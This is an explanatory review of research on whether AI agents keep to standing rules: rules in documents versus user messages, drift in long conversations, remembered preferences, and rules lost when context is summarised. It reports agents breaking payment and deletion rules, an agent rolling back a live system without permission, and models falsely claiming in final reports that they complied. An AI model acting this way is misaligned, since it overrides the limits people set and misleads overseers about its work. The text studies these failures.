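In one scenario, the agent's task was to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it noted that an alternative payment method was meant for payments the bank had returned, but used that method anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model refused to make the payment throughout all six messages.

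Agents don't reliably report such breaches. In 12 of 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied.

### Forgotten or overruled?

The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3 per cent of document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 document violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting, so it had not overlooked the rule. Across all the judged violations, 83 per cent of agents gave the user's goal as a reason. When agents stopped instead, 88 per cent cited the rule or the missing approval. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the sample contained only tasks on which pressure had changed the outcome.

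A preference for recent text doesn't explain the gap either. The agent read the document after it received the task, so the document's rule was more recent. A preference for early text could contribute. The software could too, because it summarises long histories but keeps the first message, which held the user's version of the rule. Summarising probably affected few runs, though, because the median totals suggest that the model typically received only about 14,000 tokens at a time without pressure and 23,000 with it.

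However, the two versions differ in more than who states the rule. The user's statement also named the items the rule covered, while an agent working from the document had to identify them with its tools. Some agents misidentified the items or ran a command by mistake. A user who states a rule also makes it part of the request, so an agent can please the user by following it. When the same rule appears in a document, following it conflicts with doing what the user asked.

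Other experiments have also found that models can fail to follow rules they can still restate. In the study of speaking styles, GPT-4o mini could always restate the instruction to sound sad when asked in the fourth turn, but when it wasn't asked, only 9 per cent of its fourth replies sounded sad. The user gave the instruction in this test, so the result doesn't show whether models can also restate a style set in the system prompt.

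The best evidence on the system prompt comes from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these states to predict which rule the model would follow before it wrote anything. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one based only on which rules and wording the prompt used.

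They then added a fixed vector to the model's hidden states as it wrote. In tests with four pairs of rules, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13 to 53 per cent. The model usually began with "Hello" or "Greetings", whichever the system prompt required. The vector was the same in both cases, so the model must have retained the required word from the system prompt, even though without the vector it usually obeyed the user. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) similarly concluded that models register conflicts between system and user early on but lack a stable rule for preferring the system.

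Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures, and a rule's rank probably matters more. If so, training on the instruction hierarchy could make agents less likely to follow rules in documents. Treating tool output as information rather than instructions protects an agent from malicious web pages, but it may also lead the agent to ignore a company's own procedures, which also arrive as tool output.

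The results for Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this worry. It resisted 93.0 per cent of planted instructions in *IH-Benchmark* and had the largest authority effect of the eight models, but it broke the document's rule in two thirds of runs even without pressure. GLM 5 resisted only 71.9 per cent of planted instructions, while the later GLM 5.3 almost never broke a document's rule. Two model families are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

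Lee and colleagues didn't test proprietary models or put the rule in the system prompt. They also didn't test a system prompt that tells the agent to treat the company's procedures as binding, which would give those documents some of the system prompt's authority. Until that is tested, developers who need an agent to follow a handbook rule would do well to state it in the task, along with the items it covers.

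## Do rules lose force as a conversation or task grows longer?

*Instruction drift* is a fall in compliance with a standing rule as a conversation or task goes on. For example, the bicycle shop's assistant may include tax in the first price it quotes but leave it out of the twentieth, even though the rule hasn't changed.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift by having two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might ask for lots of joy and the other for replies in French. The conversation lasted eight rounds, and each copy sent one message per round.

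To test the second copy, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the message it had received with a fixed question, and had it answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The question stayed the same, so later answers couldn't score lower just because the conversation had moved on to a harder topic.

In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo also drifted from its prompt.

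Li and colleagues suspected that the models' attention to the system prompt was declining. In one attention head of a smaller Llama model, the prompt's share of attention fell sharply between turns but stayed almost level within each turn. If added text were simply diluting attention, the share would fall with every token, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that attention and compliance falling together doesn't show that one caused the other.

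### Fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used much longer conversations in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 rules from real chats, such as making every response snarky, and left out rules that models tend to follow without being asked. Simulated users then put 50 everyday questions to ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. A response counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that turn.

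| How the rules arrived | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the first turn | 26% | about 11% |
| Three rules in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at first, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The third row exaggerates the drift, because responses had to follow one rule at the start and three at the end. A fairer comparison of the second and third rows starts from the point where both had three rules in force. From there, models did worse when the rules had arrived one at a time, even though two of those rules were more recent. If only distance from the rule mattered, they should have done better. One possible reason is that the model has already written several replies without the late rule and may keep copying them.

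When a new rule replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from following a rule it has just read. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rules. This may explain some of the decline in the first two rows, but it can't explain the last row, where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old.

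Drift also affects newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD, and found drift over 28-turn conversations. They tested only moderate and strong symptoms because mild ones had shown negligible drift. This fits the idea that models drift back towards their usual behaviour, so they have little room to drift when a rule asks for something close to that behaviour.

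Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from the intended behaviour stabilised in its tests. The stable level can still be too high for a developer. For example, a model that settled at 60 per cent compliance would still break the rule four times in ten.

### Rules that forbid and rules that require

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation grows longer but keep following requirements. Twelve models investigated a simulated fault in a web application. In the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules, and between turns 5 and 25 the user asked for a long incident report. A program checked the report against every rule.

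The table shows three of the four models' compliance with each rule at turns 5 and 25. Each figure comes from 30 runs. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rules under these conditions.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a set marker | 100 → 100% | 43 → 87% | 47 → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100% | 57 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100% | 37 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
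| No bullet points | 73 → 20% | 77 → 63% | 60 → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 93% |
| No headers | 100 → 87% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| No first person | 100 → 97% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 93% |
| No "however" | 100 → 100% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 100% |

Mistral's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, figures the abstract reports as compliance with prohibitions in general. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance fell from 95 per cent at turn 5 to 71 per cent at turn 25, and Qwen's fell from 92 to 79 per cent. Most of Qwen's fall came from the bullet-point rule, and most of Mistral's came from that rule and the one against code blocks.

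The bullet-point rule also combines a prohibition with a requirement, since the file's wording was "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points." Models tend to use bullet points in reports, so this rule probably went against habit more than the others. Gamage classes it as no harder than including the incident number, but copying a number once seems much easier than avoiding a habit throughout a long report.

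Kutomanov reviews an experiment in which Mittal found a different pattern. When models had to do a second task at the same time, they followed prohibitions almost as well as without it, but compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by up to 50 per cent. Mittal varied the workload rather than the length of the conversation, so the results can both be right, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that prohibitions are fragile.

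A better explanation may be that models copy their own replies. Once one reply begins with "STATUS:", the model can copy that opening in later replies, which would explain why Nemotron got better at following all three requirements. Obeying a prohibition leaves nothing visible to copy, but once the model breaks the rule, copying would lead it to break the rule again. Gamage thinks fading attention is the main cause but accepts that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also didn't test prohibitions that matter more, such as never revealing a password.

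### A care assistant

Drift also appears with real users. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people aged 65 or older talked to a voice assistant over three days. The assistant ran on GPT-4o Realtime, an older OpenAI speech model, and its prompt set out a procedure for each of six types of session. The one for physical wellness went from the person's goals to their current habits and then to a plan.

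Across all sessions, 10.5 per cent of the assistant's turns departed from the procedure, most often by doing something the session didn't allow or by overstepping a boundary. In the physical wellness sessions, the figure rose from 3 per cent in the first tenth of the conversation to 38 per cent between 60 and 70 per cent of the way through, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

These sessions are weak evidence that the instructions lost force. The average session lasted six minutes and about 19 turns, so little text had built up. Drift also peaked before the end, but if the instructions had steadily lost force, it should have been highest in the last turns. Drift may have risen because the assistant reached the planning stage, where there are more ways to break the procedure. The work also changed in McMillan's study, where the coding assistant wrote different kinds of functions late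 in a session. Viranda and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label the turns, found the drift labels less reliable than their other measures, and treat this analysis as exploratory.

### Distance from the rule

Compliance could fall as a conversation or task grows longer for at least four reasons: distance from the rule, pressure from the user or the environment, imitation of earlier lapses, and ambiguity in the rule. Distance is the hardest to isolate because the text after the rule also includes the model's own replies and the user's later requests.

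Xiang came closest to testing whether distance causes the lapses, by increasing the model's attention to the system prompt without changing the text. This seemed to help a small Qwen model keep answering in French over eight turns, but the difference could be chance. Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that distance had caused the lapses, because extra attention to a rule might also help a model resist pressure or bad examples.

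The number of turns alone seems to matter little. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) gave models a task in the first turn, followed by neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed. The models scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 when there was only one turn. When the user's wishes changed over the same number of turns, the score fell to 0.469. The small effect of extra turns may not hold for standing rules or much longer conversations, because the models were given tasks to complete and the neutral confirmations added little length.

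None of these experiments isolates the effect of distance on standing rules in a large commercial model. An experimenter could isolate it by giving a model a long history in which every earlier reply followed the rule, then testing the next reply. Gamage proposes a test of this kind but leaves it to future work.

### Pressure from the user or the environment

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) separated the effect of pressure from the effect of the number of turns. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. In one six-turn condition, the user kept writing "Continue." In another of the same length, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. Pressure lowered adherence to the constraints by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

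Models could still restate the brief almost perfectly in the fifth turn, so forgetting doesn't explain this. The size of the problem depends on who judges it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 8 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 93 per cent (Llama-3.3-70B) of each model's proposals under pressure as stretching or breaking a constraint that the model had just restated correctly. It scored about nine in ten of these as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters found violations in 7.7 per cent of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure. Some of that increase may reflect a harder task, since every extra component makes a budget harder to keep.

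What an agent reads during a task can also pressure it to abandon its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news articles and emails encouraged another, such as cutting emissions. None of them instructed the agent to change its goal. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

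Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift from the money an agent had invested at each step:

$$\text{drift}=0.5-0.5\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal and 20 per cent in stocks that serve the competing goal scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure to give up maximising profit, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the scores of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near zero.

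Asking an agent to double-check its work doesn't necessarily weaken its compliance. In two-turn tests, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents that had followed a rule still followed it 80 to 100 per cent of the time after a neutral request to double-check. Agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. A GLM model instead gave up correct answers and stuck to its violations.

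### Imitation of earlier lapses

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides the cleanest test of imitation. It inserted errors into a model's record of its earlier answers, and the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Because the turn number stayed the same, length can't explain the difference. Larger models coped better with long contexts, but their earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

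Models may even repeat a specific error from earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than three quarters of their mistakes matched a wrong answer they had seen.

Neither experiment tested standing rules, but Menon and colleagues found something similar with goals. They let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, chose a run in which it had drifted, and had other models take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh, now drifted too. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

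The new models inherited the fund's investments along with the record of earlier decisions, so part of the measured drift may be a reluctance to sell. In another version of the takeover, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points to the opposite limitation in earlier research on self-imitation, which inserted errors into histories but had no environment where they had consequences.

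In a further test, each model continued from its own history of 15 steps spent maximising profit, but the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The new goal was in the system prompt for all of them, so its position can't explain why only some models followed it.

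How well a model obeyed the system prompt over a user poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when a user directly ordered the opposite, but it readily inherited GPT-4o mini's drift. Drift also depended on the setting. When the agents managed a hospital queue under similar pressure, most recovered after a takeover, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

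### Ambiguity in the rule

Some apparent drift may come from ambiguous rules. Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often stated the right goal but held the wrong stocks. The original prompt told agents to use their full quarterly budget but didn't make clear whether that included money already invested. The researchers added one sentence saying that it did, then compared the two prompts in agents that took over from GPT-4o mini.

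The clearer prompt helped GPT-5-mini most, taking it from incomplete to consistent adherence. Most other models drifted about as much as before or slightly less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more. Most of the vulnerable models still inherited drift.

This comparison isolates the effect of wording better than the earlier one by Arike and colleagues. Their stronger prompt reduced drift in every model, but it added emphasis as well as clarity by telling the agent that it had "one and only" one goal and should completely ignore the other.

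Neither experiment shows that ambiguous rules lose force faster when nothing in the conversation opposes them. Menon and colleagues report average drift over the ten steps after the takeover, which doesn't separate a vague rule that loses force faster from one that does worse from the first step. A test would compare clear and vague versions of a rule early and late in an ordinary conversation. The difference could matter for the bicycle shop, because its price rule leaves little to interpret, while its rule about admitting uncertainty doesn't define how uncertain the assistant has to be before the rule applies.

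## How well do models keep to preferences a user stated earlier?

Users often mention a preference while talking about something else. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Suppose she mentions the dislike in turn 2, while choosing a birthday present, and asks about the trip in turn 40. In conversations like those in the paper, about 12,000 tokens would separate the two messages.

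The model has to treat the remark as a lasting preference and apply it to a request that doesn't mention music. It also has to avoid suggesting jazz clubs, even though they are among the city's best-known attractions. But if she then asks how the city's music developed, leaving out jazz would make the answer wrong. Following the bicycle shop's price rule takes much less judgment, because the rule applies whenever a price comes up.

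How much a preference matters depends on the request. In the examples in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but might matter when the user orders food, while being vegetarian always matters for a food order.

### A test where the usual answer is wrong

Zhao and colleagues built PrefEval, the first large test of this ability. It pairs each of 1,000 preferences, on 20 everyday topics, with a request to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. Each preference comes in three forms, for 3,000 pairs in total: the user states it in one sentence, reveals it by choosing among four options, or mentions it briefly in a conversation about something else. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chats separate the preference from the request. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers, and a manual check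 of 200 judgments found 5 per cent wrong.

When preferences were stated outright, accuracy started at about 80 per cent and fell below 30 per cent once five turns separated the preference from the request. According to the abstract, accuracy was below 10 per cent for most models after ten turns. This matches the results for restaurant requests, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each scored 7 per cent. But across all 20 topics, the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested most fully averaged between 10 and 17 per cent.

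The researchers favoured pairs where models that hadn't seen the preference tended to violate it, so a low score mainly shows that the preference had little influence on the answer. These figures don't mean that the models got nine in ten ordinary requests wrong.

Two simple aids made a large difference. One was adding a reminder, after the request, to consider the earlier discussion and respect the user's preference. The other was retrieval, in which software finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the request and repeats them in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy over the 20 topics.

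| Model and method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, no help | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, reminder | 99% | 87% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, retrieval | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, no help | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, reminder | 92% | 48% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, retrieval | 85% | 63% | 51% |

After ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet applied the preference almost every time when the prompt reminded it to. Its failures without a reminder therefore came mostly from not using a preference it could find. After 300 turns, the reminder helped much less, so distance had become an obstacle for Claude 3 Sonnet, though not for every model. On restaurant requests with a reminder, GPT-4o fell from 98 per cent at 10 turns to 23 per cent at 300, while o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, scored 98 per cent at both.

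Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. Without help, models mostly gave generic advice that broke the preference and showed no awareness of it. With help, this error became rarer, but models sometimes cited the right preference and then recommended something that broke it, or invented a preference the user had never expressed. Claude 3 Sonnet also often declined to answer because it couldn't find the preference. Invented preferences and unhelpful answers became more common as conversations grew longer.

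The researchers also moved a preference to different places in a fixed 100-turn conversation. Both Claude 3 models followed it clearly less often when it came around turn 50 than near the beginning or end. This suggests that the lost-in-the-middle effect applies to preferences as well as facts, though the researchers tested only two models from 2024 on four topics.

Models were more likely to follow the tested preference when the user had also stated preferences on other topics. Even an earlier preference that contradicted the tested one helped, and in three of four models it helped more than an unrelated preference did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that several preferences together draw more attention to what the user wants. In the experiments on rule lists, adding rules made models less likely to follow them, but those models had to satisfy every rule in one response, whereas each request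 here tested a single preference.

Fine-tuning also helped. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 80 per cent of the topics, with at most ten turns between preference and request. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model did better without help than the original model did with retrieval, and the gain held at gaps of 70 turns. Although the training used only preferences stated outright, accuracy on restaurant preferences mentioned in passing rose from 2 to 55 per cent. The model seems to have learned a general habit of looking for preferences in the prompt.

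### Preferences that users only hint at

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 invented users, each with ten preferences expressed in four ways. For example, a user who prefers dancing to the gym can say so directly, mention it during a longer conversation, or hint at it by wondering how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill. In the fourth version, he reveals it over several sessions, first planning to try the gym, then struggling to stick with it, and finally enjoying a dance class.

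The contexts ranged from 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. Its ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.88). GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better on all three measures than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

The next table shows which changes lowered the scores. "Yes" means a statistically significant drop on all three ratings.

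| Model | Hint instead of direct statement | Longer context, 2,000 to 142,000 tokens | More text after the preferences, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | Yes, at each step | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes, at each step | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Yes, at each step | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Only at the first step | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Not reported | Not reported |

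The weaker models' results changed little when the preferences were harder to find, but this doesn't show that those models cope well. Guo and colleagues suggest that they hardly used the preferences in the first place.

The last column separates the effect of distance from that of length better than the experiments on instruction drift did. Both contexts had 142,000 tokens. One had unrelated chats scattered through the user's history, and the other had 105,000 tokens of unrelated chats after the history. The two GPT-5 models did worse with the second, so the distance between the preferences and the request seems to matter even when length stays the same. However, putting the chats after the history also moved the preferences towards the start of the context.

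The hints were clear enough that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered about 95 per cent of true-or-false questions about suitable options when it saw only the relevant conversation. When the context was 37,000 tokens long and users revealed their preferences through experience, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5 per cent on a sample of these questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

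Multiple-choice questions are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56 per cent of them right without seeing any conversation, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. When a user dislikes something, the three wrong options often all include it, so the right one stands out. PrefEval's multiple-choice version also has one suitable option and three that violate the preference. Its scores are much higher, up to 74 per cent without help after ten turns, perhaps partly because models can pick the option that stands out.

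At 142,000 tokens, a reminder, three worked examples and retrieval helped the GPT-5 models about equally. The reminder added about 35 tokens to the prompt, compared with roughly 2,100 for the examples. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped the GPT-5 models more than the other two methods did. It was already the best method for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 142,000.

Models did worse when they had to infer a new preference from ones the user had expressed. For example, someone who buys only cruelty-free cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. The GPT-5 models scored lower on inferred preferences with a reminder than on expressed preferences without one.

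Models may also get some answers right by guessing what a certain kind of person likes. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), accuracy across the tested models fell when a user's preference went against the stereotype. GPT-5 models reached only 40 to 55 per cent accuracy on preferences that users had implied.

### Stored profiles

Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry preferences from one chat to the next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A *profile* is a short description of the user that software inserts into the prompt. *Retrieved memory* consists of past exchanges that the software selects for each request. It turns the request and each exchange into lists of numbers, $q$ and $h$, and picks the exchanges with the highest similarity:

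$$\text{similarity}(q,h)=\frac{q\cdot h}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) begin with instructions on how to personalise, followed by the 20 memories most similar to the request. One version tells the model not to force unrelated memories into its answer, while another tells it always to look for a connection.

Storing the user's dislike of jazz moves it from a remark many turns back in a user message to a short entry in a block about the user, which can be present from the first turn of every new chat. The block may be in the system prompt, as in Claude's apps, or beside the request. Wang and colleagues put the retrieved exchanges before the request and the profile after it. Storage also turns a passing remark into an explicit statement, which models tend to follow better, though the summary may drop a qualification.

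A profile includes the user's dislike of jazz whatever the user asks, but retrieval can miss it because a question about New Orleans may not resemble a remark about jazz. More elaborate memory systems are meant to solve this by extracting facts from conversations and combining them. In a small test with Qwen3-235B, Guo and colleagues compared one such system, Mem0, with plain retrieval. The two were almost equal for preferences stated directly, but Mem0 raised the awareness rating from 3.70 to 4.29 for preferences revealed through experience.

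### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

A model could get a perfect score on PrefEval by applying every preference it finds, because every request calls for one. *BenchPreS* (2026) also counts preferences that a model should have left out:

$$\text{selectivity}=P(\text{applied}\mid\text{appropriate})-P(\text{applied}\mid\text{inappropriate})$$

A model that applies everything scores zero, and so does one that ignores everything.

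Some models use information from stored user profiles far too much. Wang and colleagues asked 13 models questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. A score of 100 means the answer contained no unnecessary personal references. Without any user information, every model scored above 99. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the score when the model first had to consider whether it needed the user information.

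| Model | Profile | Retrieved memory | Both | Both, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 100 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 | 81.0 |

The software first checked whether a request needed retrieved memory, and for many of these questions it may have inserted none. That could explain why retrieved memory appeared almost harmless here, so the comparison doesn't show that retrieved memory is safer than a profile when either is actually in the prompt.

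*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems often insert irrelevant material. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o mini's restraint score was 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 48.2 with Mem0. Qwen3-32B scored 73.0 with plain retrieval and 32.2 with Mem0. Mem0 helped a different model notice hinted preferences in another study, but here it led both models to overuse personal information.

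A profile can also make advice narrower. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's advice included 87 per cent of the options useful to a user when it had no information about them, but only 34 per cent when it had their profile. Profiles also made models take the user's side on questions that called for a neutral answer, and reversing the stored preference made 94.8 per cent of the answers switch sides. In PrefEval, by contrast, a preference from ten turns earlier often had almost no influence. The models and requests differed, but the contrast suggests that if a preference is moved next to the request, a model that would have ignored it may instead apply it too heavily.

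*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant misuses user information in subtler ways, by repeatedly bringing up the same preference, revealing private details in the wrong setting, or continuing to use information the user has asked it to forget.

Most of the irrelevant references disappeared when the model was asked to check whether it needed the profile, but the check did much less to broaden its advice. Given both kinds of user information, Claude Haiku 4.5 included 31 per cent of the useful options before the check and 39 per cent after it, compared with 83 per cent when it had no user information. In *BenchPreS*, an instruction to use only suitable preferences reduced misuse in every model tested, though by widely varying amounts, and only slightly reduced correct use.

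PrefEval's reminder is an instruction to answer consistently with the user's preference, with no option to set aside a preference that doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on requests where a preference applied, so it could make models more likely to apply preferences to requests where they are irrelevant.

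## What happens to rules when a long context is summarised?

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but had told it "don't action until I tell you to." She twice ordered it to stop, then ran to her computer and shut it down.

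Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction when it worked on her real inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she blamed context compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links to the size of her inbox. The diagnosis is Yue's own. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the database entry describes an attempt to delete emails.

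*Compaction* means replacing earlier context with a shorter summary to free space. It can remove a rule altogether, whereas instruction drift leaves the rule in the context but with less effect.

### How compaction works

The software that runs an agent keeps count of the tokens in its history. When the count reaches a set share of the context window, the software sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarise it. It then discards the history and continues from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, a different team from the one that studied stored profiles, describe the step like this:

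$$\text{if }\ \ell(H)\ge\alpha L_{\max},\ \text{ replace } H \text{ with } C(H)$$

Here $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the context window, $\alpha$ is the share of the window that must be full to trigger compaction, and $C$ is the method that shortens the history. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a trigger at 80 per cent, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many agents wait until the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. The model doing the task usually writes the summary too.

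Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. Longer histories didn't get much longer summaries. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, wrote 672 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 857 tokens about one ten times as long. The summary of the longer history therefore had less room for any one rule, because it had to cover far more material in almost the same space.

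Rules are at a disadvantage when a model summarises a long context because the summary is meant to help the model continue its task. Anthropic's default summarisation instruction tells the model to include anything that would help it continue, such as the current state and next steps, but doesn't mention rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information they need to continue the task, and that they need rules only to continue it correctly.

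Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Missing Boundary* that progress is easy to summarise in positive terms, while rules often state what an agent must not do. A summary can leave the rules out and still read well. In one of their examples, an operator asked an agent to plan how to undo a failed software release, but not to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to wait for the release owner. The summary gave the objective as recovering the service, noted that the check had failed, and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. On its next turn, the agent rolled back the live system. When the summary also included the operator's rules, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

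In the bicycle shop, a summary of the conversation would probably record the customer's brake problem and the parts she has considered. Her preference for answers of at most three sentences doesn't help solve the problem, so the summary could easily omit it.

### How often rules disappear

To measure the loss, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing rules, such as giving measurements in metric units. They put one rule in the first user message of each long history, then shortened the history using eight methods. GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there, and it agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries that were checked. On average, only 17 per cent of the rules survived. The table shows the survival rate for six of the methods.

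| Method | Tool-use histories | Research histories | Chat histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's instruction | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's instruction | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's instruction | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's instruction | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's instruction | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

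The average isn't a good guide to any particular product. Two of the eight methods don't write summaries and kept almost nothing, while the other six averaged about 23 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini did far better than the open models on most histories, even though its histories were 220,000 tokens long rather than 100,000. The chat histories were also unusually hard because each joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a rule from the first may well have looked irrelevant by the last.

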